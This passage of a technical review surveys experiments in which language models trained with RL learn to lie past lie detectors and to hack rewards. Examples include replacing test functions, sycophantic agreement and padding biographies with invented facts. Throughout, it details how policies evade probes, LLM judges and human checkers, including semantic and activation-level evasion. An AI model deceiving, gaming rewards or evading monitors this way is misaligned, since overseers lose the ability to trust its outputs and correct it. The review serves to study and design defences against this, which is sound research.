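The average reward for a lie exceeds the reward of 1 for a truthful answer only if recall, r, is below 1/3. At a recall of 57%, the average is 0.29, and at 70% it is −0.1. The reward model was trained only on which answer in each pair the labeller preferred, not on these values, but the conclusion hardly changes. Lies win more than half of the comparisons only if recall is below about 0.38. At a recall of 57%, they win 38% of them, so a policy that followed the majority of labels would give truthful answers.

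The policy that lied in 93% of its answers must therefore have produced lies that passed the detector much more often than the lies in the dataset did. The detector's scores support this. If the policy had lied indiscriminately, the detector would have flagged about 57% of its lies, but almost all of its answers scored below the threshold the researchers used during labelling.

Sample answers from another GRPO policy, which Cundy and Gleave trained with a detector recall of roughly 68%, illustrate how lies can pass. A visitor to a museum exhibit asks whether anyone has independently verified its claim that a company has reached an environmental goal. According to the background facts, the claim is fabricated and the company is not pursuing the goal. The detector gives the dataset's lie, a plain yes, a lie probability above 0.9999. One of the policy's answers, that nobody has verified the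 claims but that they rest on the company's publicly reported goals, scores about 0.000002. Another, that the goals are part of the company's "verified corporate strategies" and that no independent verification is needed, scores 0.0006. A third, a direct lie, scores 0.12.

The first answer is partly true, and Cundy and Gleave classify it that way. Some of the measured evasion may therefore be half-truths on which GPT-4o and the detector disagree, rather than outright lies that are harder to detect. Half-truths would still leave a reader with a false belief, but the 93% would depend on which of them the judge counts as lies.

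Many of the lies that evaded the threshold still scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A stricter threshold would have caught them after training, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

### How the reward model learns which lies pass

The policy received information about the detector only through the reward model, so it could learn which lies pass only if the reward model had learned this first. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the exact reward of each answer rather than on preferences between pairs. Its training data therefore showed directly which lies the detector had flagged. They treat it as a stand-in for a more powerful reward model.

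The reward that this model gives to a lie depends on how likely the lie seems to pass. If it assigns a probability p to passing, the expected reward is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which exceeds the truth's reward of 1 when p is above 2/3. With no clue from the wording, p is just the share of lies that pass, or 1 − r. For a lie to reach 2/3, its wording must have features that are at least 2r/(1 − r) times as common among passing lies as among flagged ones. Higher recall raises this requirement steeply and also leaves fewer passing lies from which to learn the features:

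| Detector recall | Passing lies among 58,500 pairs | How many times as common the features must be |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25,155 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 17,550 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 5,850 | 18 |
| 95% | 2,925 | 38 |
| 99% | 585 | 198 |

Cundy and Gleave's measurements fit this account near the turning point. At a detector recall of about 60%, the reward model correctly classified about 80% of flagged lies and 70% of passing ones. Out of 100 lies, 40 pass, and the reward model correctly classifies 28 of them. It misclassifies at most 12 of the 60 flagged lies as passing. So of the lies it classifies as passing, at least 28 out of 40, or 70%, do pass, which is just above the required two-thirds.

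As the account predicts, policies trained with the more informative reward model needed higher recall to become honest. They stopped lying only above a recall of about 75%, compared with about 60% for policies trained with the reward model based on preferences. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need a better detector to keep policies as honest as before.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy explains the whole pattern. When recall fell from 88% to 70%, the share of passing lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. A threshold could account for some of this difference. The policy needs only one kind of lie that scores above the truth, even if the reward model fails to recognise most passing lies. A modest improvement in the reward model can raise that kind of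 lie above the threshold, and GRPO then reinforces it across many prompts. The reward model's accuracy on lies from the dataset is also a poor guide to how it scores the new ones that the policy writes.

The evidence therefore supports the view that the policy learned which lies pass the detector. It may have picked a suitable lie for each question, or learned a general style that passes for almost any question. With very weak KL regularization, it clearly learned a general style.

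### Exploration and KL regularization

The main experiments used a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1. When Cundy and Gleave varied β at a recall of about 70%, strong penalties brought the rate of lying towards zero. At values below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that passed the detector. At 0.001, every answer began with a bracketed remark about responding with caution, followed by "Initial reports suggest" and the rest of the same template. A developer who read a few of these answers would notice the problem immediately. At 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a policy could lie most of the time without such an obvious sign.

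Under the theory in the previous section, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a passing lie against the truth by exp(1/β) at the exact optimum. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a passing lie could start out thousands of times rarer than the truth and still end up more common. With β = 1 the factor is 2.7. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, and the calculation assumes that the reward model scores passing lies correctly.

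That assumption fails when few lies pass the detector. When the detector's recall was about 91%, changing β had much less effect on honesty, and Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had not learned from the few lies that passed. A strong penalty is therefore most useful with a mediocre detector. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers will keep the penalty strong, because training pipelines for reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β.

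DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. The strength of the KL penalty made no significant difference. At about 90% recall, the rate stayed below 10% even with very weak penalties.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the contrast to exploration. GRPO can reinforce whichever sampled lie does best, while DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to separate the wording that helped a lie pass from the rest of the example. DPO policies seem to have learned roughly how often the labellers preferred lies, without learning which lies to tell. At a recall of 82%, the lie wins in about 23% of pairs under the formula, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers.

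The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of exploration, because the DPO version also included an extra term that makes preferred answers more likely and an adjustment for noisy labels. Either of these could have reduced lying. The comparison also does not show that off-policy training is safe in general, since DPO could learn to evade from a fixed dataset containing many answers from a policy that evades.

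### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They replaced GRPO with a close variant. They also adjusted the KL penalty continuously, so that policies of every size moved about the same distance from their reference models.

Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that GPT-4o judged deceptive and the detector did not flag at a fixed threshold. With a detector recall of 99% during labelling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend for Llama was robust at recalls of 80% and above, though the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model. For Qwen, the trend was clear at 90% and 99%. At lower recall, the trends were weak or absent.

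The 14% rate of undetected deception and the detector's 1% miss rate are based on different thresholds. The 14% counts lies that the detector scored below a fixed lie probability of 0.999, which in the 2025 experiment corresponded to a recall of only about 80%. A detector set to catch 99% of lies would have flagged some of those answers. The 14% is also not comparable with the 8% in the earlier GRPO run, which included every lie, flagged or not.

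GPT-4o was also instructed to count the omission of important details as deception. In one example, the background facts include a leak of an activist's personal data to the company she is protesting against. She asks how well the protest is going, and a 70-billion-parameter policy replies with advice about police patrols and counter-protesters. This answer omits the leak and scores 0.0009 on the detector, while a more confident answer with the same omission scores almost 1. The detector's score seems to have depended here on how the answer handled the omission, which is consistent with the difficulty of classifying hedges and omissions in long reports.

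With a weak detector, even a much larger policy still lied on most test questions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the DolusChat answers with ones the models had generated themselves, a 70-billion-parameter policy lied on 78% of the test questions at a detector recall of 60%, and an 8-billion-parameter policy lied on 84% at a recall of 64%.

#### The reference model's share

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often a reward model scores an undetected lie above an honest answer. Up to a detector recall of 80%, larger reward models did this more often, which could have been expected because they learn the labellers' preferences from fewer examples. At higher recall, there was no clear trend with size. Policies also tended to lie more when their reward models more often scored undetected lies above honest answers.

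A second trend worked in the opposite direction. Larger reference models produced fewer undetected lies before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model. The researchers regressed the final rate of undetected deception on the reward model's preference and the reference model's own rate. The two effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 groups of experiments, and the reward model's effect was clearly larger in the other two.

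Some of these groups had very few runs, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive because they did not vary the two factors independently. If they are right, much of the benefit of scale came from a more honest starting point and only some from better oversight. A developer could not rely on the same benefit for claims that even a large model often gets wrong, because the reference model already makes many errors on them.

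### False positives when the data change

In their main experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained and used the detector on the same kind of data. They also tried detectors trained on other data, since a developer may have no expert labels for the task at hand. Detectors trained on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, led to rates of undetected deception close to those with the original detector, especially for larger models and at recalls of 90% or more.

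The drawback was a large rise in false alarms. For the Qwen models, the MASK detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at 90% recall. The original detectors had flagged less than 3% for models with more than a billion parameters. Changing which model wrote the answers also caused false alarms. A detector trained on answers by commercial models flagged more than half of the truthful answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at high recall. The researchers recommend training the detector on the model's own answers whenever the labelled data come from that model.

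In SOLiD, the experts review every flagged answer, so false alarms cost money but do not reduce recall. With a fixed budget, they also reduce recall. Suppose a detector with 90% recall screens the 40-claim report, which has four wrong claims, and the experts can make ten checks. At a false positive rate of 3%, the detector flags about five claims, and the experts can check them all. At 30%, it flags about 14. If the experts choose ten of those at random, they check 2.5 of the four wrong claims on average, and the effective recall drops to about 63%. A GRPO policy in the 2025 experiment might well have turned deceptive at that recall.

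#### Rejecting flagged answers without review

A variant called SOLiD-Defer removes the experts from this stage by giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether it is true or false. Cundy and Gleave calculate that this saves 48,600 expert labels for 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, assuming the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

With f for the false positive rate, a truthful answer now earns 1 − 2f on average and a lie still earns 2 − 3r. For a policy that cannot influence the flags, lying pays if

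r < (1 + 2f)/3

With few false alarms, the limit stays close to 1/3, and it rises only to 2/3 even if the detector flags half of all truthful answers. Training with a detector that has a recall of 99% would therefore still favour honesty. But the reward model also learns from false alarms which truthful wordings trigger the detector. If every lie triggers it, the best policy is to tell the truth in wording that the detector doesn't flag.

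In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, the variant gave mostly honest policies at recalls of 80 to 90%, much like ordinary SOLiD. Between 90 and 100%, lying increased again, and one policy at 95% lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms revealed information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this reversal. At recalls of 90% and above, both procedures led to undetected deception rates of roughly 10 to 20%. Results at lower recall were noisy. The variant did no worse even with a MASK detector that flagged up to half of the truthful answers.

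The larger study is better evidence on this point, but neither experiment measures how the variant affects the quality of truthful answers. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie, so a policy could not lose useful content by avoiding wording that the detector often flags.

### From whole answers to single claims

In SOLiD, an undetected lie earns more than the truth. This is a stronger incentive to lie than counting unchecked claims as correct, which gives an undetected error and a true claim the same reward of 1. Under that rule, a policy that cannot influence selection earns 1 − 2r for a wrong claim, which is never more than it earns for a correct one. It therefore has no reason to replace facts with falsehoods, though it would still gain if it could hide the errors it makes anyway.

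SOLiD is the better model for cases where a false claim earns more reward than a true one. A cheap judge may score a precise but invented figure above an honest statement that the evidence is unclear. In a research report, that could apply to many of the claims that experts never see. The turning point near 60 to 75% recall has no direct equivalent for errors that nobody prefers, because it arose under different rewards.

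Long reports also give the reward model much less to learn from. Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, and each label covers one short answer. In our 40-claim report, one claim in ten is wrong, and a single reward covers all 40. A reward model would need many more reports to learn which wordings of an error escape selection. Verdicts on individual claims would remove that need and make the policy's own errors easier to correct, but they would also give the reward model clearer examples of what passes.

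Both SOLiD studies also labelled the data once, before reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps sending new outputs to experts could discover and penalise a new style of error, but only if the selection rule sometimes picks outputs that contain it.

### People as the checkers

The simulated experts in SOLiD recognise every lie that reaches them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well real people recognise a model's errors before and after it trains on a reward that imitates human judgement. No rule selected outputs for checking, and people judged the outputs only after training, so the study concerns the step after selection.

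The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs. A pilot study had found that people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem.

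They then recruited 35 people for the questions and ten students with programming experience for the code. Each person had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, did not know whether the output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. The whole study took 150 hours of human work:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after training |
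|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so people approved more outputs without getting better ones. In the middle case, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

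The programming result is the closest to risk-targeted checking, because the reward covered a small and predictable part of each program's behaviour. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a person wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people relied more on simple tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

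#### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, have since argued that faults in the training code produced much of the effect in the question-answering results. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of the examples they examined, the text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it had to score each argument by how convincing it sounded. When they reran the original set-up, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

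Chandna and colleagues fixed the version that used general preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the policy's stories short and hid the story from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Full access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although the original drop in accuracy did not recur when access was restricted again.

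Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's limited view followed earlier research in which human judges also had incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the published paper does not mention the restriction. They did not repeat the study with human checkers or retrain the other two versions. They also report milder faults in the programming task. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

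The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training would produce such outputs, at least for question answering, but the measurements of human error still describe how people judged those outputs. The repaired experiment is also consistent with the theory of the previous section, in which the same kind of reward produces accuracy when the policy can find correct answers and evasion when it cannot. A policy without the story could improve its arguments but not its answers, while the policy that was given the story did improve its answers.

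If people do become worse at recognising a trained policy's errors, risk-targeted checking has another weak point after selection:

errors found = errors made × share selected × share recognised

In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that people recognised fell from about 70% before training to 52% after it. At those rates, if the rule still selected three of the four wrong claims in the 40-claim report, the experts would identify 2.1 errors before training and 1.6 after it, even though the number of errors and the rule's performance had not changed.

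## Experiments that penalise or discard flagged outputs

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared subtracting a penalty from the reward when a monitor flags an output with discarding the flagged output from training. Neither method uses an expert, and the flag itself changes what the policy learns, unlike in risk-targeted checking. The policy still gains when the monitor misses an error, so the experiments show which kinds of monitor a policy learns to evade.

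### Three loopholes and two monitors

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). Each training step used 16 outputs for each of 16 prompts, so a monitor scored about 102,000 outputs over the usual 400 steps. This is far more than human experts could check, and it gave the policy many more chances to find the monitor's weaknesses. They ran every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data. All the results come from this one small model, which answered without reasoning first.

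They built three environments. Each has a loophole that the model found in training without any prompting towards it:

- **Coding.** A program earns 3 points for passing all its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The model can replace the function that runs the tests, so a wrong program gets full marks.
- **Medical chat.** The patient's message ends with a leading question, which is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a physician's reference answer earns 1, and agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5.
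- **Biographies.** The reward adds up scores for detail, correctness and quality, but detail counts double, so the model can gain by inventing facts.

The researchers could label almost every hack because they knew the loopholes. A developer who trains a model to write research reports has no such list of expected errors.

One monitor was a probe on the policy's activations, trained on examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination from other tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. The researchers tried to set thresholds that would flag about 5% of honest outputs. For comparison, they also measured the model before training, after training without the loophole, and after training with the loophole but no monitor.

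In the coding environment, the penalty for a flagged output was 3 points, equal to the reward for a correct program. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Policies trained with the judge ended up slightly better at programming than before training, while those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Training without the loophole produced policies that were much better at programming.

### Random errors and patterned errors

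Both monitors had looked fairly accurate beforehand, with the judge right 86% of the time and the probe 76% on a test set of hacks and honest programs. To separate the effects of accuracy and evasion, Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the policy learned about programming.

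The researchers explain the result at 90% accuracy by comparing average rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.8. By the time hacking usually takes off, the policy solves about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 + 0.35·3, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or about 1.25. With recall r and false positive rate f, the same calculation gives

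hack: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 1.55 − 3f

so hacking pays whenever r − f is below 0.65. Applied to the rates that the researchers measured before training, the formulas give:

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
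| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these figures, the 70% monitor should have done much worse than the judge, because it leaves hacking 0.75 points ahead while the judge leaves the two options almost level. Yet the monitor did at least as well. The judge must have lost some of its initial advantage during training, as one would expect if the policy learned the judge's blind spots. The probe's failure is weaker evidence of evasion, because its initial recall was so low that hacking was well rewarded even for a policy that did nothing to hide it.

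Because the simulated monitor's errors are random, it catches the same share of hacks whatever the policy writes. The policy can therefore lower its expected penalty only by hacking less, though it may keep hacking if that still increases its expected reward after the penalty. With a real monitor, the policy can also learn to lower r. If recall on hacks fell from 67% to 30%, a hack would earn 2.6 points on average.

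#### A controlled test with arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the same idea on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They call an error random if, once one knows whether the answer is right, the chance of the error does not depend on the question or the wording. A systematic error does depend on them, so its frequency can change as the policy changes. The researchers added errors of both kinds to a perfect verifier and measured how many sums the trained models got right:

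| Wrong answers that the verifier also accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, but accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word could ruin the policy. The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they led to different behaviour. Models added "Certainly" to otherwise normal working and then had little incentive to improve further. To use "python", they wrote imitation code followed by a made-up result and stopped doing the arithmetic.

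The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it did worse.

False alarms that followed a pattern did much less damage. One verifier rejected every answer in English, even the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. So a policy can adapt its wording to a verifier and still become more accurate, as long as the verifier does not reward wrong answers.

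The harm a pattern does to training also depends on how reliably it works. When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule at all, and training was close to normal. The weaker patterns also did less harm as they became less reliable.

#### Patterns that no policy exploits

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and similarly concluded that how much an error harms training depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one study they cite, wrong programs that passed incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the gap did not grow over 800 steps. In another, policies exploited six of eight biases that researchers had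 planted in a judge and never found the other two. In Egashira and colleagues' work, too, one model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote the word "python", so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, and experiments in which random errors reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the general pattern may not hold equally well for other model families.

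A selection rule based on risk scores belongs with the patterned verifiers. If its score depends only on the text, it always makes the same mistake on the same text, and usually a similar mistake on similar text. Its errors can be random in the sense used here only if the developer adds randomness to the selection. Recall estimated on a fixed test set is therefore the rule's recall before the policy adapts, which may be much higher than its recall at the end of training.

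### Evasion in the text and in the activations

A policy can get past a probe in two ways. In **semantic evasion**, it writes outputs that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In **representation evasion**, it changes its activations so that the probe scores the same text lower. Wong and colleagues worry more about representation evasion because it could also mislead other tools that read a model's activations, while nothing in the text looks unusual.

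They separated the two by also running the trained policy's outputs through the original model. If the probe misses a hack even on the original model's activations, the text alone is enough to cause the miss. The difference between the probe's scores on the trained and original models, which they call representation drift, measures the effect of changes in the activations. A negative value means that the trained policy's activations look less like a hack to the probe.

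Semantic evasion came first in all the runs with a probe penalty. Representation drift followed only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and one nearby layer. The policy had no direct access to the probe and learned only from the penalties. Someone who examined only the finished policy would see both evasion and drift but could not tell which had come first.

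A developer can rule out representation evasion by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did in SOLiD. The frozen model's activations depend only on the text, so the policy can change the score only by changing what it writes. The main concern for a selection rule is then semantic evasion, which also appeared first.

#### A probe that weakened without any hacking

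One run shows how the probe can deteriorate unnoticed. Wong and colleagues had set its threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of outputs early in training. The policy never took up hacking, so every flag was a false alarm. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, which made it far more accurate on the training outputs, and someone watching only those outputs would have seen no problem. But when the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%.

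This would not count as evasion if judged only by the monitor's accuracy in training, but the same change in the activations would have hidden many hacks if hacking had begun later. The result comes from a single run, in which the low threshold produced an unusually high number of false alarms.

#### Training the probe on the policy's own hacks

A new probe, trained on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, was harder to evade. When the researchers repeated the same three runs with this probe as a penalty, hacking never broke out and the activations did not drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. Changing only the order of the training problems was enough to bring back the drift. The approach also requires a developer to let the policy hack first and to recognise the hacks, which is much easier with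 a known loophole than with factual errors of many kinds.

### Evasion that carries over to other judges

The judge read only the policy's output, so only semantic evasion could work against it. In the first three seeds, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. Wong and colleagues gave the same outputs to three judges not used in training, and their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates are uncertain (the interval for the first is 19% to 50%), and the researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed accurate.

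An automated analysis of the outputs found dozens of presentation features that correlated with the judge's verdicts on hacks. A few of the features associated with missed hacks became several times as common when the policy trained against the judge. But each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so the analysis does not fully explain the large fall in accuracy.

Because of this carry-over, a second automatic judge used to detect evasion may well accept the same wrong claims that a policy has learned to get past the selection rule, and so overstate the policy's accuracy. Judges often share weaknesses. One study in the review by Gupta and Joshi found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine judges together were worth about two independent votes.

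Better judges helped, but test results before training did not predict which judges would be better. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, had almost the same accuracy on the test set (85.7% and 85.2%) and the same recall (67%). After training, policies monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training and reduced GLM's.

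### Penalties against discarding

A stronger penalty makes hacking less rewarding, but it also increases the monitor's share of the policy's training signal. Wong and colleagues measured this share as the average penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the rest of the reward. They varied it by changing the penalty's size, the threshold, and how the monitor acted. A penalty could apply only above the threshold or rise gradually with the monitor's score.

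When the monitor's share was larger, fewer runs ended in hacking or useless output (r = −0.65). Representation drift also tended to be larger, though this correlation was much weaker (r = −0.24, where negative drift values mean more evasion). Light penalties failed because the policy hacked openly despite the occasional loss and had no need to evade.

Very strong penalties failed in another way. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into outputs that did not attempt the task, such as an almost empty program. On a hard problem, nearly every output in a group was wrong, so the few that the probe did not flag scored above the average even if they contained nothing useful, and GRPO reinforced them. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed this way, most of them where the monitor contributed more to the reward than the task did.

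Discarding flagged outputs removes the penalty. The researchers left these outputs out of the comparison within each group, so they did not push the policy in any direction. For probes, the representation drift disappeared, probably because the update no longer contrasts flagged outputs with unflagged ones and so does not directly push the policy away from activations that the probe recognises.

Hacking continued in some of these runs through semantic evasion, and when judges served as the monitors, discarding flagged outputs worked no better than penalising them. The reward values may explain this. A hack that escapes the monitor keeps its full 3.5 points, while an honest attempt averages 1.55. A hack that the monitor catches is discarded without a penalty, so the only hacks the policy learns from are those the monitor misses.

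When Wong and colleagues discarded every true hack, as a perfect monitor would, hacking still emerged in four of ten seeds. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong. Programs that replaced the tests but were correct stayed in the training data and earned full marks, so the policy learned to replace the tests, which led to hacks.

Long reports could have the same problem. A policy that states exact figures without good grounds will sometimes be right. If the developer excludes the wrong figures from the reward but keeps the ones that happen to be right, training can still strengthen the habit of guessing. Penalising the wrong figures would at least count against that habit.

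### Easier tasks and the supply of honest reward

In the coding environment, a hack earns the same 3.5 points as a correct program, so hacking brings no advantage on a problem that the policy always solves but is the only route to a high reward on one that it never solves. GRPO compares outputs for the same problem, so an average over all problems hides this difference. By the formulas above, hacking under the 90% monitor lowers expected reward at the average success rate of 35%, but raises it on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

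Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with three sets of problems of equal size, on which the model initially succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest, where hacking also began to rise rapidly about 70 steps later. Monitored runs showed the same trend. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set barely changed the rates of hacking, so the difference between the sets was more than a delay.

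Task difficulty could affect hacking for reasons other than how much reward models can earn honestly, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) separates the two more cleanly. It studies models that try to hack, fail, return to honest work and later hack successfully. On easier tasks, one model never returned to hacking, but another, which solved fewer problems, still did. The researchers then kept the tasks the same and limited how many correct outputs could count in each step. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

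In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating likewise began in some models when their true performance stopped improving. But trained models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and the researchers think this is because the hacks were also harder to carry out there. The two findings are compatible, since the second concerns difficulty during testing, after the models had learned to cheat. Together they suggest that hard tasks encourage evasion most when evading is easy. This probably applies to factual claims, because inventing a plausible figure takes no more skill on an obscure topic than on a familiar one.

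This is a reason for a developer with a weak selection rule to train first on questions that the policy can often answer correctly. This approach does not solve the problem for hard claims, which most need checking.

### Improved designs in medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to raise recall, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, chose a more capable judge, and used probes to discard outputs instead of penalising them.

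In medical chat, the improved probe and judge cut the policy's rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions by 22 and 23 percentage points respectively, to the level seen in training without the loophole. The policy's medical accuracy fell by about one point with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

This success would not carry over when human checks are limited. At its new threshold, the medical probe caught 75% of bad answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of good ones. Discarding those good answers does little harm beyond wasting computation. A selection rule with the same rates would flag about 20 claims in the 40-claim report. With only ten checks, its effective recall would be 37%, not much better than the 25% from choosing ten claims without a rule.

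#### Biographies

The biography environment is the closest to checking a long text claim by claim. One AI model extracts up to 20 claims from a paragraph about a famous person, and another compares each claim with the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The correctness score is the share of claims that the article supports, and the detail score is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1.

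The double weight on detail rewards the policy for inventing claims. Suppose a biography has six claims and the article supports three. Adding one more false claim lowers the correctness score from 0.50 to 0.43. At normal weight, that claim also adds 0.067 for detail, which roughly cancels the loss. At double weight, it adds 0.133, so the total reward rises. The policy therefore hallucinated even though the verifier checked every claim. The monitor was a second layer that judged the whole biography, and its flag lowered the reward for true and false claims together.

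The average scores after training show how much the designs differed (the number of claims here is the detail score times 15):

| Training | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.5 | 23% |
| Without the double weight | 5.6 | 49% |
| Double weight, no monitor | 14.4 | 11% |
| First judge | 14.0 | 9% |
| Improved judge | 6.0 | 32% |
| First probe | 14.0 | 10% |
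| Improved probe | 13.2 | 11% |

The improved judge reduced reward hacking by 86.2 percentage points, which eliminated it by the researchers' definition. That definition counts a biography as a hack only if it is very detailed and the article supports less than 20% of its claims. The judge prevented this extreme padding with invented claims, but two-thirds of the claims still lacked support, clearly more than after training with a better-balanced reward that lacked the loophole. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the verifier saw only part of each article.

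The first judge probably failed because it could barely distinguish hacked biographies from the others, rather than because of evasion. In a small test before training, it flagged 29% of hacked biographies and 25% of the others. When the researchers removed either the lower threshold or the more capable judge from the improved design, much of the benefit disappeared.

The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. The researchers had trained it on Obeso and colleagues' hallucination data, and it caught 68% of hacks in a test set. As hacking rose sharply during training, it caught only about 30% of the new hacks. The lower recall may reflect evasion or a kind of hallucination that the probe had never handled well. Easier prompts and discarding flagged outputs, which had helped elsewhere, made the probe's results slightly worse.

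Other work has had more success with probes on this kind of text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe scores as the reward itself to train a model to hallucinate less and correct its own hallucinations. The poor result for biographies may therefore be due more to this probe than to a weakness of probes in general.

The claims for the improved designs have become more modest. An earlier abstract of the study, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reported that they reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper claims a return to the level before training for only some designs, and Wong and colleagues stress that better monitoring cannot replace a carefully designed reward.

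## What chain-of-thought monitoring shows about hidden errors

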